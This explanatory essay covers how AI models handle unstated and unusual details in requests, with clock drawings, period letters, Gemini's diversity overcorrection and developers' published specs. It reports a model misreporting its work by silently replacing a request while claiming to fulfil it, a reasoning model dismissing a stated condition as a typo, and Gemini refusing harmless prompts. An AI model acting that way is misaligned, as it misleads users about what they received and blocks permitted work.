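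The guesses were also unstable. Success on the same requirement varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another when the prompts left it unstated than when they stated it. After model updates, success fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly double the share for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce answers that people could skim. A developer relying on that default would have had no warning, because the prompt had not changed.

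Stating every requirement can also make models less reliable at meeting them. Models met 98.7% of requirements when prompts stated them one at a time, but when a prompt stated 19 together, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 79.7%. If GPT-4o's chances of meeting each requirement were independent, it would meet all 19 in only about 5% of answers. Some requirements conflicted with one another, but models met others less often for no obvious reason. GPT-4o, for example, became 81.3% less likely to use analogies and examples.

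One remedy was to have a program choose which requirements to state. For Llama, this shortened prompts by 41% to 45% and raised average accuracy by 3.8%. All these models are now old, but OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* still advises developers to revisit their prompts and avoid bloated context. The sensible approach for someone who wants something unusual is to state the unusual details and let the model fill in the rest.

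Users may find it hard to correct a model's wrong guess, even though a defender of typical readings can point out that they are free to do so. Laban and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them gradually to 15 models. Average performance was 90% when the models received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it arrived in pieces. The models filled in missing details too early, then relied on their first answers even after the user had told them more. The researchers expect real conversations to go worse, because the simulated user was unusually cooperative and always supplied everything the model needed.

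### What a wrong guess costs

The best reading of an incomplete request depends on how many people want the typical thing and how much it matters to the others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of people who send a certain request want the typical thing and 20% want one particular alternative. Giving the alternative to someone who wanted the typical thing costs 1, while missing the specific wish costs 5. The expected losses are:

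typical answer = 0.2 × 5 = 1.0

specific answer = 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

The typical answer suits four people out of five but has the higher expected loss of the two answers. Asking a question first means a loss of 0.3 for everyone, but its expected loss is lower than that of either answer, provided that people reply and the model can then deliver what they want.

More generally, let q be the share of people who want the specific thing and c the cost of missing it, with the opposite mistake still costing 1. The typical answer loses q × c on average and the specific answer loses 1 − q, so the typical one is better only when:

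q < 1 / (1 + c)

When c is 5, that means fewer than about 17% of people. If the penalty for asking a question is 0.3, the model should give the typical answer when q is below 6%, ask when q is between 6% and 70%, and give the specific answer when q is above 70%.

An explicit detail pushes q close to 1. If 98% of the people who type "2:35" mean it, the expected loss is 4.9 for drawing 10:10, 0.3 for asking and 0.02 for drawing 2:35, so the model should draw 2:35 without asking.

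The typical answer does better when people's unstated wishes vary. If the 20% want ten different things in equal numbers, choosing one of them satisfies only 2% of people and has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 + 0.18 × 5, or 1.7. The typical answer is then a better guess, although asking a question is still better than either.

A model can also give the typical answer and mention what it assumed. Suppose reading the note adds a loss of 0.05, and an alerted user can correct a wrong answer for a loss of 1 instead of 5. The expected loss is then 0.05 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.25, slightly less than the loss from asking a question. If a correction adds a loss of 2, the expected loss rises to 0.45 and asking is better. The results from Laban and colleagues are a reason not to assume that the loss from a correction is small.

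Developers may underestimate these losses because some users never notice them. If half of the people who wanted the specific thing don't notice the replacement, the typical answer's loss, estimated from complaints, will be 0.5 instead of 1.0. The typical answer will then look better than the specific one, and a developer who trains on that feedback will reward the wrong behaviour. The average also doesn't show that the same 20% of people bear the entire loss from typical answers.

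### Four requests

When a user asks for a clock without giving a time, 10:10 is a reasonable default. If the user had 2:35 in mind, they left that detail out, so the failure is in the request. Asking would seldom be worthwhile, because most people probably don't care about the time, and those who do could want any of hundreds of other times.

A request that gives the time in digits is specific enough. Anyone who can read a clock would know what to draw, and GPT 2.5 Sunburst got every requested time right from digits alone. The failures of other models therefore lie with the models or their developers. Ideogram 4.5 seems to lack the ability, while MAI Image 2.5, which succeeded only with a drawn dial, may never have learned what "2:35" looks like. Either model's training objective may have penalised wrong times too little, but outsiders can't check this.

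"A Victorian letter" is much vaguer. It could mean an ordinary letter from any year of Queen Victoria's reign (1837 to 1901) or the popular idea of one, full of elaborate courtesies. Someone writing a comic sketch may want the popular idea, in which case a caricature is a fair reading. A historian preparing a lesson would want something closer to a surviving letter. A model could usefully ask which one the user wants, and if it doesn't ask, it should at least state its assumption.

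Suppose the user asks for a letter from a Philadelphia Quaker to relatives travelling in Europe in October 1862, mostly household news, in the plain speech of surviving letters. If the model replies in modern business English or fills the page with prayers, the request is not to blame. The user didn't list every modern phrase to avoid, but a historian of the period wouldn't need that list. If we required one, almost every failure would be the user's fault.

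Deciding between the remaining causes takes evidence about the particular model. A few hundred examples greatly improved GPT-4.1's period style, so the model had more ability than its ordinary answers showed, and its developer's training had not brought that ability out. This may not apply to the letter's content, because a model may not know what such a household talked about in 1862.

### Google's correction for variety

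In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini assistant's ability to generate pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. According to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024), users had complained about historically inaccurate pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about apparent refusals to draw white people.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) apologised and acknowledged that some of the images were inaccurate or even offensive. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes Raghavan as saying that Google's tuning for variety "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

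Showing a range of people makes sense when a request is loose. Asked for a picture of a doctor, for example, a model might otherwise draw the same kind of person every time. In a picture of German soldiers from 1943, the same adjustment overrode a detail that the request implied. Google did not want inaccurate historical images, so this was a specification failure on the developer's side. Raghavan's word "tuning" leaves open whether the fault was in the training objective, the standing instructions or both.

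The pictures differed from the usual substitutions, because a Black Viking is not the most common picture of a Viking. But the cause was similar, in that a general tendency outweighed the details of a particular request. The pictures also show a risk of increasing variety to prevent substitution, since a more varied set can be less faithful to the request.

### How developers say models should read requests

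OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to consider the purpose of a request as well as its wording. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a model that can't tell what a user wants should give a robust answer or a safe guess, stating its assumptions or asking questions as appropriate. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and before booking anything, the assistant says it will assume that the user prefers non-stop flights.

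The same document lets a model set aside an instruction that seems to be a mistake, such as one with a missing "not", although the model should ask before taking any action with serious consequences. This helps when the instruction really is a mistake, but a model that treats every unusual detail as a mistake will give the typical answer. One reasoning model, for example, treated "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" as a typing error.

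OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that its models need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describes the aim as understanding what people want instead of following instructions word for word.

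The new rules limit this in two ways, so it is not general permission to give people the typical thing. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI criticising models that follow instructions only literally, but also any model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that preferences a model infers from context must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority. A user who asks for a clock showing 2:35 should therefore get that time, even if most people prefer to see a different one.

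Implied details are harder. Suppose an assistant remembers that a user likes short, modern prose, and the user then asks for the 1862 letter without mentioning style. The memory and the date imply conflicting styles. By Mowshowitz's summary, context should not override the details of a request, which favours the style of 1862. However, Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach models what to do in difficult cases.

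In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. Anthropic also asks Claude to check with the user when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and to respect standards that the user would not think to mention. A faithful Quaker letter depends on unstated standards of this kind.

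When a model replaces an explicit detail with something typical, it is usually breaking its developer's published rules. In those cases the rules are sound, and the fault lies in the training, the model's ability or some less visible instruction. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its Model Spec, and *SpecEval* (2025) tested such gaps directly. In one of its examples, GPT-4.1 broke a rule about being "rationally optimistic" by making unrealistic guarantees.

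### Replacing the request without saying so

Suppose an assistant draws a clock at 10:10 and adds, "Here is your clock showing 2:35." The picture is a mistake, and the sentence is also false. Even without the sentence, giving the user the picture implies that it is what they asked for.

Developers' rules treat this as a separate problem. Under the 2025 Model Spec, a model that cannot fulfil an instruction should say so and then follow the rest. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty in the 2026 version includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to pass off a watered-down result as its full effort when it has decided to withhold some help, and calls this a form of dishonesty.

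Whether a silent replacement is dishonest depends partly on whether the model had any sign that its output was wrong. An image generator that has never linked "2:35" to the position of a clock's hands has made an error rather than lied. An assistant that vouches for the picture without checking it is at least careless. The case for dishonesty is stronger when a model's reasoning restates an unusual condition, dismisses it as a typo and solves the familiar problem, but the final answer never mentions the change. The condition was already in the reasoning, so the answer could have included the assumption.

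The evidence from period writing is less clear. Reasoning models can usually pick out the authentic passage when it appears beside their own weak imitation, but this doesn't show that they detected the weakness while writing.

If every answer carried a warning, users would soon stop reading them. With the earlier numbers, where a warning adds a loss of 0.05 but reduces the loss from an unnoticed error from 5 to 1, a warning is worthwhile when the chance of such an error is above about 1%. In Cazzaniga's test, 66% of the pictures that current models made from digits had at least one clock wrong, so most of those models should have warned the user or checked the picture. GPT 2.5 Sunburst made no errors in its nine pictures, so a routine warning would only have been a nuisance.

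To warn users only when it has failed, a system has to detect its failures. It could have a vision model read the clock before showing the picture, although such models sometimes report what is typical instead of what the picture shows. A user who knows that the hands are wrong can attach a drawing of the dial or switch to another model. A teacher who doesn't notice may put the picture on a worksheet about telling the time.
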